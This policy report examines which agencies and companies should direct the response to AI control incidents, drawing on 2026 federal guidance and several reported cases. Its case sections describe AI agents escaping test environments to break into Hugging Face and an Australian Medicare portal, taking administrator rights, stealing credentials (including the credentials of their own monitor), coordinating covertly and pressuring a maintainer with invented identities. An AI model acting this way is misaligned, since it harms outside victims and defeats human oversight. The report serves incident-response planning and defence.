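# Who Is in Charge of a National Response to an AI Incident: Armed Forces, Intelligence Services and Civil Authorities

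## What is an AI incident, and who can respond to one?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, for any reason, causes harm or a serious risk of harm. Most incidents concern only a company and its customers. A few could grow so large that armed forces, intelligence services, police, civil cyber agencies, regulators and emergency managers would have to act at once, together with the company that trained the system. A national response depends on how these bodies divide the work and which of them directs it.

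The question became practical with AI agents, systems that carry out a task by taking actions themselves, such as running programs or using websites. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. In the summer of 2026, several leading AI companies said that their models had escaped from test environments. On 16 October, three US agencies published guidance on such events, as The Vanguard USA reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civil agency that coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber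 controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the guidance voluntary but the most detailed the federal government had issued so far on securing AI test environments.

### From AI incident to loss of control

The term "AI incident" covers cases with very different causes. Suppose a thief hides an instruction in a web page, and a company's AI agent reads the page while paying invoices and sends the thief money. This is an AI incident because an AI system did the harm, even though the thief planned it.

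Official definitions have often been narrower. In a CISA exercise with more than 50 AI experts, SecurityWeek reported, an incident had to endanger the AI system, another system it enabled or created, or the information on them. That definition suits an attack on an AI system but is a poor fit for an agent that is working properly and breaks into someone else's servers. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, slides for a NIST workshop, Nelson (2026) listed several roles AI can play in an incident, including victim and deceiver, and marked victim as the one that fit the working definition.

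NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) introduces a new term, the control incident. (An executive order now requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, as ExecutiveGov explained; the name does not imply superhuman ability.) In a control incident, one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator uses these measures to set the limits of the task or maintain human oversight. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

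A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. For example, an agent under test might find a password to its company's live network, and an engineer might cancel the password before the agent uses it. The company would still learn that its test environment had exposed a live password.

Loss of control is much more serious than a control incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In one of the paper's scenarios, many agents compete for a resource, such as electricity or cash in the financial system, and exhaust it before people can intervene. A company that can still switch off its agents at little cost has had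 only a control incident.

Not everybody defines "loss of control" this way. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that the term appears in a California statute, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but has no agreed meaning. Apollo's proposal, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) by Stix and colleagues, grades events by severity and persistence into Deviation, Bounded Loss of Control and Strict Loss of Control. Gruetzemacher notes that earlier frameworks define the term more broadly than he does, including the one in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) by Somani, Friedman and colleagues. A response plan that starts when someone declares a "loss of control" would therefore start at a different time under each definition. Gruetzemacher's narrower definition also requires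 a judgement about how costly it will be to regain control, which nobody is likely to know on the first day. A control incident is an easier trigger, because the operator only has to show that an agent did something significant that nobody told it to do.

Even that can be hard to show.

### Source and target

The guidance centres on the distinction between a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or the information on it is the target, and a control incident, in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's server. But an agent that moves physical machinery without authorisation, or makes payments that nobody approved, has caused a control incident without any hacking, and an ordinary ransomware attack is a cybersecurity incident with no AI agent at its source.

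Under existing cyber plans, responders start with the victim and work towards the intruder. In a control incident, they would do better to start with the agent's operator, who may be able to stop the agent but may not know that it has done anything.

Most cases depend on the word "uninstructed", which NIST, NSA and CISA apply only where neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads (a prompt injection), or someone builds a secret trigger into the model (a backdoor), the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition therefore excludes the case of the thief's web page, but it covers an agent that exploits a setting an engineer carelessly left open, because the engineer didn't instruct the agent to use it.

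The exclusion makes sense because the two cases need different responses. A malicious instruction comes from a person or a government, and the response includes finding them. If the action was uninstructed, there may be nobody to find. The fault then lies in the model, its training or its controls, and every other copy of the model may behave the same way, which is why the agencies ask operators to investigate and pause similar agents as well. The first case is likely to involve police and intelligence services, and the second the developer, meaning the company that trained the model and usually holds its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and activity logs. Mixed cases are harder to classify. An agent might obey a hostile instruction and then go well beyond it, and people could disagree about which part was the "primary cause".

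In the first hours, responders may be unable to tell whether an attacker directed an AI agent or the agent acted on its own. An engineer at the victim's end sees similar logins, commands and network traffic in both cases. The evidence that would settle the question is in the agent's instructions and the record of its reasoning. Ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may not capture a prompt injection or an agent's unauthorised actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which reports what more than 400 participants told NIST at its workshop in May 2026. Investigators also cannot rely on running the agent again, because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. A backdoor is even harder to trace, since the instruction may be in the model's weights and not in any log. If somebody has stolen the model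 and runs it on other machines, the developer may have no logs of those runs.

### The ten practices

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. Its ten practices cover everything from preparing for an incident to disclosing it publicly. The details below draw on the fuller account by a law firm's attorneys in the National Law Review.

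| Stage | Practice | What the agencies ask of an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access their task needs; send network traffic through a monitored gateway; build a fast way to stop them |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff | Score severity, hold drills, let outsiders report problems, bring in external auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network; plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
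| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from logs and monitoring; attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve weights, logs and refused actions; have people verify key facts and models from another family cross-check them |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the agents involved, pause similar ones, cancel credentials they obtained, close hidden routes back in |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuild from known good copies; replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
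| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then share further information voluntarily |
| Report | 10. Public | Publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The agencies' advice goes well beyond ordinary software security. They tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. They also warn that a clumsy recovery from an incident during training could reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time.

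The ninth practice comes closest to addressing who is in charge. Under it, an operator should first meet its legal duties, including any duty to report cyber incidents to CISA and law enforcement. It should then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to two specialist centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA, and explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage. A single event may therefore be reported to a civil cyber agency, law enforcement, a standards body and an intelligence agency. None of the ten practices, as the National Law Review describes them, puts one of these bodies in charge. This is not a serious fault in a text for companies, but it leaves a company without any indication of which body will give it instructions.

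The legal duty to report is also weaker than it sounds. A 2022 law would require covered operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the White House was still reviewing the final rule on 11 November 2026, and until the rule takes effect CISA can only encourage most private organisations to report. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), Parnes complained that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is unfair to the eighth practice, which asks operators to give victims quite a lot, but the complaint is right about timing, because where no other law applies, the operator decides when to tell a victim what happened.

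MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split its main incident manual into one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm. The notice for NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, lists clarifying coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. This is a separate problem from how government agencies should divide the work between them.

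### The water utility example

A hypothetical case illustrates that problem. An AI agent belonging to a US company is running without permission on 10,000 servers, some of which it rented and others it hacked, in twelve US states and three other countries. One water utility has lost its control system, the computers its staff use to run pumps and valves. On the first day, nobody knows the cause.

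Nobody knows the cause, and there are several possibilities. The agent may have acted on its own, which would make this a control incident. A criminal or a foreign state may have instructed it. Someone may have stolen the model. The utility's failure may even be unrelated to the agent and have happened in the same week by chance.

Whatever the cause, the response has five tasks. Detection means noticing that something is wrong and confirming that it is real. The utility's staff see dead screens and a cloud company sees a strange customer, and somebody has to work out whether the two are connected. Attribution means establishing who or what caused the attack. Containment means stopping the system from spreading or doing further harm. Here the cloud companies could disconnect the rented servers, but the owners of the hacked ones may not know that anything is wrong. Removal means deleting every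 copy of the agent and closing the routes by which it could return. Recovery means returning the utility and the damaged servers to safe operation.

Gruetzemacher's sequence is close to this one, with "verification" as the second step. He insists on separating containment from removal because a contained system may have left dormant copies on many devices, and responders who lift restrictions too early would have to start again. In practice the tasks overlap. A town needs water before anyone has finished attributing the incident, and participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

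How responders contain an incident depends on what they think they face. For accidental loss of control, where many systems interact badly, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt a stock exchange. For what he calls adversarial loss of control, where the AI system itself works against human control, he proposes deliberate escalation, from closer monitoring through shutting down networks to cutting the power supply. (The federal guidance instead uses "adversary" for whoever gives the agent hostile instructions.) He thinks officials could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas escalation needs authorisation at the level of national security. The scheme is conceptual, and nobody has tried it in an emergency. It also does not cover detection or verification, which officials in the water utility example would need in order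 to know which half of the scheme to use.

### Responders, and what "in charge" can mean

Four groups could take on parts of this work. Armed forces have units that can operate against computers abroad, and people and equipment for large physical emergencies. Intelligence services collect secret information, mostly about foreign actors, and may know whether another state is behind an attack. Civil authorities are the broadest group: police investigate crimes, cyber agencies such as CISA help victims, regulators supervise industries, and emergency managers help people who, for instance, have no safe water. The developer knows the model best and can stop the copies running on its own machines.

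People who ask which of these should be "in charge" may mean any of four things: capability, legal authority, coordination or command. Capability is the practical ability to do a task. In the example, the developer may be able to recognise its own agent in a server's records when no government agency can. Legal authority is permission to do the task, and a different body often holds it. A military cyber unit might be able to wipe a hacked server in Ohio but have no legal authority to access it. Coordination is the power to bring bodies together and align their work. Command is the power to give binding orders.

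Government plans usually use the term "lead agency" for the body responsible for directing or coordinating a response or one defined part of it. The term therefore covers both command and coordination, and US cyber plans give different agencies the lead for different parts of the work. Suppose the developer wants to keep some of the servers running so that it can study the agent, while the utility wants all of them shut down immediately. A lead agency that only coordinates can ask the two to agree, but one that commands can decide, provided that the law lets it give orders to private companies and someone involved knows how to carry them out.

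## Who acted when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

As far as is publicly known, companies did most to stop the AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026, though in one case a software maintainer did. Government agencies took reports, opened investigations and asked questions afterwards. US law enforcement heard about the break-in at Hugging Face within days, but Australia's government did not hear for almost three months that an agent had entered one of its own websites.

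### Hugging Face: the missed warnings

The Hugging Face case has the fullest record. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August 2026, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their investigation covered the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, so it cannot show who told whom in the following week. The evidence for that week comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and press reports that rely partly on unnamed sources.

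OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped through a flaw in an internal software store, found login credentials that people had left exposed online, and used them to enter Hugging Face in search of material to help with the test.

OpenAI had signs of trouble long before Hugging Face did. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages in the software store and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the store, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement store. The tests resumed on 7 July,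 and the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

OpenAI noticed the behaviour first but did not treat it as an emergency. By its own account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The report's remedies include a plan to settle who inside the company may pause an agent, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear in July. The plan also covers notifying affected parties, but its list of decisions does not include telling a government.

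The company also claims that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June a tool raised an alert, and the people who investigated let the test continue.

### How Hugging Face cut the agents off

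Hugging Face itself ended the attack on its systems. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the timeline the company issued on 27 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

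Hugging Face's investigators first sent the attack records to leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. The investigators found the rest only after they had worked out the disguise. A victim with less expertise might have stopped at the first search and left most of the stolen credentials valid.

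### Which dates are right?

Press accounts give conflicting dates, mostly because they date different things. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which puts detection on 11 July. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday the 13th. Both dates can be right if the earlier one refers to the first automatic warnings. Several security tools picked up the attack as it happened, but nobody connected the signals or raised their priority in time. The 11th was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

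OpenAI probably discovered on 20 July that its own agents were involved. The company had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates this contact to 16 July. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of unusual activity in its research systems. This fits Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), which reports that staff spotted clues in the logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. At that point they still thought the problem was internal.

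The next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two of them. Hugging Face also told them that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Reuters' sources were evidently describing this exchange when they said the companies first communicated about the hack around 20 July. The Journal was evidently describing it too when it wrote that OpenAI took about ten days to tell Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name any. A month later, OpenAI's own report confirmed most of the dates in the story.

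Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the model behind the attack almost by accident, by comparing information about a routine request. Hugging Face had the server name in its records but had written on 16 July that it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI had the agents' logs and the stolen credentials but was investigating what seemed to be a separate problem. If Hugging Face already had the server name on 17 July, when OpenAI contacted it as a customer, they could have made the connection three days sooner.

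### Stopping the agents at their source

Hugging Face could shut the agents out, but only OpenAI could switch them off, and that took much longer. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from the company's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and took full control of a machine outside their test environment. OpenAI is now building a mechanism that will end a test automatically if the staff it alerts do not respond quickly.

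Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model. They found signing keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to make themselves administrators. Gruetzemacher's insistence on separating containment from removal looks sensible here, because the first group's tools were still available to the next.

OpenAI blocked the test entirely on 20 July. By 23 July its staff had reported that every job using that family of internal models was shut down, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July, 16 days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family.

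### What US agencies did

In its statement of 16 July, Hugging Face mentioned a report to law enforcement agencies but did not name them. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted the company. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. If the source is right, the FBI knew about the hack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face could not have told the FBI the cause, because it did not know the cause either.

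OpenAI's account of its initial response names experts working for its outside lawyers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and then METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and the maker of the software store. It names no government agency. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Rozen, 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). The official did not say when Kratsios was briefed, so the White House may have learned of OpenAI's part before the public did or from the same announcement.

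There is no public evidence that CISA or the NSA took part, though either may have helped quietly. In early August the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, both spoke at Black Hat, a large security conference where they could have mentioned any such help. Cairncross described a "network of connections" between industry and government that would adapt to breaches as they happened, and argued that regulation would be obsolete almost at once. Andersen praised a new clearing house for reporting software flaws with the help of AI. In CyberScoop's account, *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), neither described anything his office had done about Hugging Face.

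A network of this kind is the loosest form of coordination and has no lead agency. The July case was a mild test of it because both companies wanted the agents stopped and the damage was modest. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had reached five sets of test solutions, but it found no harm to customer data. In the water utility example, an official would have to deal with thousands of server owners, some of them abroad, who had never heard of the developer. A network of existing contacts would not include most of them.

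Members of Congress reacted within days. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a "kill switch" bill that would have the Department of Commerce accredit outside auditors and create a post to oversee AI security, according to a news report reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. On 31 July the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), raised concerns that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened, and that safety filters can keep defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack. Hugging Face had already contained the attack by then. Legislators have no power to stop an agent through an inquiry, but they can use one to establish responsibility and prepare for the next incident.

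### The Australian Medicare portal

In Australia, the victim did not notice the intrusion. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When a website denied it some of the information, the agent bypassed the restrictions and entered the systems behind a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance. It opened non-public files and wrote others to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The government said the agent had not reached any individual's medical data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

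The government learned of the breach 84 days later, on 10 September. Apparently nobody knew about it for the first 54 days, until OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while investigating misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI took another 30 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. It sent the report to a public email address that researchers use to report security flaws. Services Australia took five more days to notify the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles both foreign signals intelligence and the defence of the country's networks.

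A legal reporting deadline would have shortened the delay that angered Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, but only the part after OpenAI discovered the break-in. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, the period in the US law on critical infrastructure, the Australian government would have heard on 14 August, still 57 days after the break-in. To shorten the earlier part of the delay, OpenAI or the government would have had to detect the agent sooner. Albanese conceded as much when he said that the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

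OpenAI's 30-day delay in telling Services Australia about the Medicare breach is harder to excuse. The company had already been through the Hugging Face affair and was rewriting its incident response procedures. It published its technical report on 26 August, 15 days after finding the Medicare breach and 15 days before telling the agency.

Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of Australia's "extreme concern". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese also raised the case in a speech at the UN. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models had taken actions it did not intend. The government opened an investigation and warned of legal consequences.

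The roles of individual agencies are less clear. OpenAI reportedly notified Services Australia, which passed the notice to the Signals Directorate. That chain does not include the Australian Federal Police or the national cyber coordinator, who brings agencies together in a major cyber incident, though either may have joined the investigation later. Canberra shares some of the blame with OpenAI for the slowness. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts revealed delays and worries there.

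Nobody has described stopping this agent, and its test run was presumably over long before August. The remaining work was to find out how far it had gone. Albanese's government said the agent might also have affected a national health statistics institute, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department. These bodies answer to three different governments, so federal and state officials had to work together to find out how large even a small, months-old break-in with no known harm to patients was.

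### Cases that other operators disclosed

During tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The institute counted 19 such actions. In the most serious, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and used invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm.

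A government ran this test, so nobody had to notify it, and it could examine its own logs and decide what to publish. But its agents still reached the open internet, and the project still depended on an outsider, the maintainer, to notice the code and keep it out.

OpenAI was slower to disclose an attack by a swarm of its agents on a German wiki. The company confirmed the attack only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, though the employees' claim was about executives. It classed the event as misalignment, meaning that a model had failed to act as intended, but did not say what it had known or when. The employees' account remains an allegation, but if it is accurate, a developer can keep a control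 incident secret until a journalist finds out.

Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their models hacked real systems, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July concerned three organisations and tests dating back to April.

### Did private parties do the containing, and did governments learn late?

The table compares the four cases. "Not public" means that no account has established the answer, but an agency may still have acted.

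| Case | Date of event | First detection | Who contained it | When government learned | Which agency acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July | Hugging Face on its own systems; OpenAI at the source, 19–29 July | Of the hack, by 16 July; of the cause, by 23 July | FBI reportedly received a report; no public role for CISA or the NSA |
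| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, 11 August | Not public | 10 September | Services Australia, then the Signals Directorate from 15 September |
| UK test runs | Not public; disclosed in August | Not public | A software maintainer rejected the malicious code | The government body was the operator | AI Security Institute |
| German wiki | Not public | OpenAI staff, reportedly weeks before the press | Not public | Not public | Not public |

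Private parties contained the agent in both cases where the containment has been described, and in July this took two companies. This evidence is thin and probably overstates the private role, because we only know about cases that a company, a government or a journalist chose to publish. An intelligence service that had stopped an agent on a foreign server would have had good reason to stay silent. Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, with its own security team, its own computing power and people who could run an AI model on the evidence within hours. A water utility would probably need outside help from the first day, and might have to ask a public agency for it.

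Whether governments learned late depends on what they needed to know. Australia's government learned late by any measure. In the United States, the FBI apparently had a report by 16 July, three days after the attack ended, but the cause was not known until OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

Police acting on the early report would not have known the cause and would probably have looked for a human attacker. Meanwhile, the model that had attacked Hugging Face remained in use at OpenAI for days after the FBI reportedly received the call.

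## What can each responder do that the others cannot?

No single responder can carry out all five tasks of a response. The developer and the victims each hold part of the evidence, and police can obtain evidence that people don't want to hand over. Civil cyber agencies know many of the companies at risk. The most forceful measures would do enormous harm to people uninvolved in the incident.

### Detection

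Evidence of what an AI agent did is usually held in two places. Parnes, who co-founded a security company, points out that when a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has the record of its steps, while the companies whose systems it uses have the login, cloud and database logs. He advises companies to treat an agent's own account of its work as a claim, not evidence, because agents have weakened their own monitors.

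Developers can have an agent's logs and still not notice what it did. By Parnes' count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. He thinks the true number of cases is over 80. In one case, an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days.

A body that receives reports from many companies could detect patterns that a single victim cannot. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes graded warning levels. Isolated incidents in deployed systems are level 2, and a consistent pattern across different deployments is level 3. At level 5, controls have failed, harm is widespread and few ways of containing the system remain. One company may recognise its own level 2 incident, but recognising level 3 requires reports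 from several companies. A civil cyber agency or a government AI testing institute could do this if companies report to it.

### Attribution

The developer is best able to find out whether anyone instructed an agent. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that, under the federal guidance, developers should preserve the test environment, the agent's reasoning and checkpoints as well as ordinary logs. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved at earlier points in its training, and comparing them might show when a dangerous behavior appeared.

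But the developer has reasons to withhold this evidence. The guidance doesn't cover legal privilege, and the National Law Review article advises companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, so that the findings stay privileged. An official trying to restore a town's water might then have to negotiate for the one document that explains the failure. With a court's approval, police can demand records, search premises and seize equipment. They can also question people, which matters if an employee stole the model, and they know how to preserve evidence for trial.

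Government testing institutes can check the developer's explanation. NIST's testing centre drew on its experience of running secure tests of leading models when it helped write the guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An institute that has already tested a model may recognise its typical behaviour in a victim's logs. It would still need the developer's records to find out what instructions the agent had during the incident.

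Intelligence services are most useful when the evidence points abroad. The NSA combines signals intelligence, a centre for working with companies on cybersecurity and an AI security centre. In the water utility example, it might intercept foreign officials discussing the attack, which neither the developer nor the police could do. Officials in a simulated National Security Council meeting found attribution essential to shaping the international response, according to *Infinite Potential*, from the US policy research organisation RAND. However, interception works only if somebody ordered the attack or talked about it. If the AI agent acted on its own, an intelligence service could spend days looking for an order that does not exist.

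### Military cyber units

Military cyber units can attack computers in other countries, which civil bodies normally don't do. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, described its missions as operating and securing the army's network, defending it and attacking other networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command is using AI agents in all three, with people checking the results. If copies of a dangerous agent were running in a country that refused to help, a military unit might be the only responder able to reach them.

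The armed forces depend on others for part of this ability. In spring 2026, US Cyber Command and the NSA set up a joint task force to put AI models on their most secret networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, but its technical expertise comes mainly from the NSA's AI centre and its models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

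Cyber weapons are also less precise than people tend to assume. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that their effects have been mostly limited because attackers have struggled to predict what their operations will do, work within complex secrecy rules and assemble enough experts. Sulmeyer expects AI to relieve mainly the shortage of experts. Unpredictable effects are a serious problem when the target is an innocent company's hacked server, which may also be running a hospital's appointment system.

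A unit that already runs a network can defend it more easily than an outsider can. Hackers entered the US Air Force's cloud system in early 2026, and the Pentagon's cyber defenders dealt with the threat, according to an unnamed source in Business Standard's *Hackers breach US Air Force cloud system, but critical operations safe*. Those defenders would know much less about the pumps of a small-town water utility.

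### Removal and recovery

To remove an agent, somebody has to clean or rebuild every machine that holds a copy. The developer can do this on its own machines and tell others what to look for. A civil cyber agency such as CISA can pass the warning to thousands of owners, but it cannot rebuild their servers. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, Chris Harris, an executive at the security vendor DTEX, says the government lacks the resources to help private companies at the necessary scale because it concentrates on its own protected networks. DTEX sells security to such companies, so Harris has an interest in saying this, but the arithmetic in the water utility example supports his claim.

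Recovery depends first on the people who run the damaged service. The utility's engineers know which pumps they can work by hand. If the town goes without water for several days, emergency managers will have to organise deliveries. Soldiers may be most useful at this stage because they can bring trucks, purification equipment and generators.

The table sets out practical means only. Legal limits may prevent a responder from using them.

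| Responder | Detection | Attribution | Containment | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Monitors its agents | Has instructions, logs and weights | Stops copies on its own machines | Identifies copies elsewhere | Advises on a safe restart |
| Victims and infrastructure owners | See logins and damage | Have a record independent of the agent | Disconnect their machines | Rebuild them | Restore the service |
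| Intelligence services | May see activity abroad | Collect foreign communications | Guide action abroad | Look for copies abroad | Little |
| Armed forces | Monitor military networks | Analyse attacks on those networks | Act against computers abroad; guard sites | Clean military systems | Transport, water, generators |
| Police | Receive reports of crime | Searches, interviews, evidence for trial | Seize equipment | Seize equipment | Little |
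| Civil cyber agencies | Compare reports from many victims | Share technical findings | Warn owners | Tell owners what to look for | Advise victims |
| AI testing institutes | Recognise known behaviour | Check the developer's explanation | Test proposed controls | Help to recognise copies | Test the model before a restart |
| Emergency managers | Receive reports of lost services | Little | Little | Little | Organise relief |

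### Containment as a ladder

Gruetzemacher bases containment on what an AI system needs to keep running: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. He lists them roughly in order of how much shutting each one down would harm everyone else, with data centres first and electricity last.

How responders should use this list depends on whether the AI resists. Automatic circuit breakers suit accidental failures because these stop once the systems are disconnected. The breakers act before anyone has diagnosed the fault, and engineers can reset them quickly.

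Gruetzemacher proposes a ladder of deliberate escalation against an AI that resists and would adapt to each measure. Officials seek approval from a higher level for more severe steps, and they do not lift a measure until they have verified that the threat has gone. He borrows the ladder from nuclear strategy, where it was mainly a way of signalling resolve, and uses it to keep the response proportionate and make sure someone with enough authority has approved it.

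He divides both kinds of response into three severity classes. The measures in the table are his, while the last two columns apply them to typical patterns of ownership.

| Class | If the AI resists | If the failure is accidental | Who owns the infrastructure | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, a defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments, human checkpoints | The developer or a single cloud company | The owner and its customers |
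| 1: significant limits | Divide or shut down networks, deny computing power, act with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, divided national networks, controls on computing | Cloud and telecoms companies, often in several countries | Businesses and public services that use them |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shut down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cut links across borders | Power companies, grid operators and manufacturers, some of them public | Whole populations |

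As an example of Class 0, Gruetzemacher describes a rogue agent in a data centre creating and distributing malware that exploits many unknown software flaws. Somebody notices and terminates the agent. The malware may already have done great damage, but stopping the agent required action at only one data centre. The developer or the data centre's owner can act at this level without asking anybody, and knows what else will stop working as a result.

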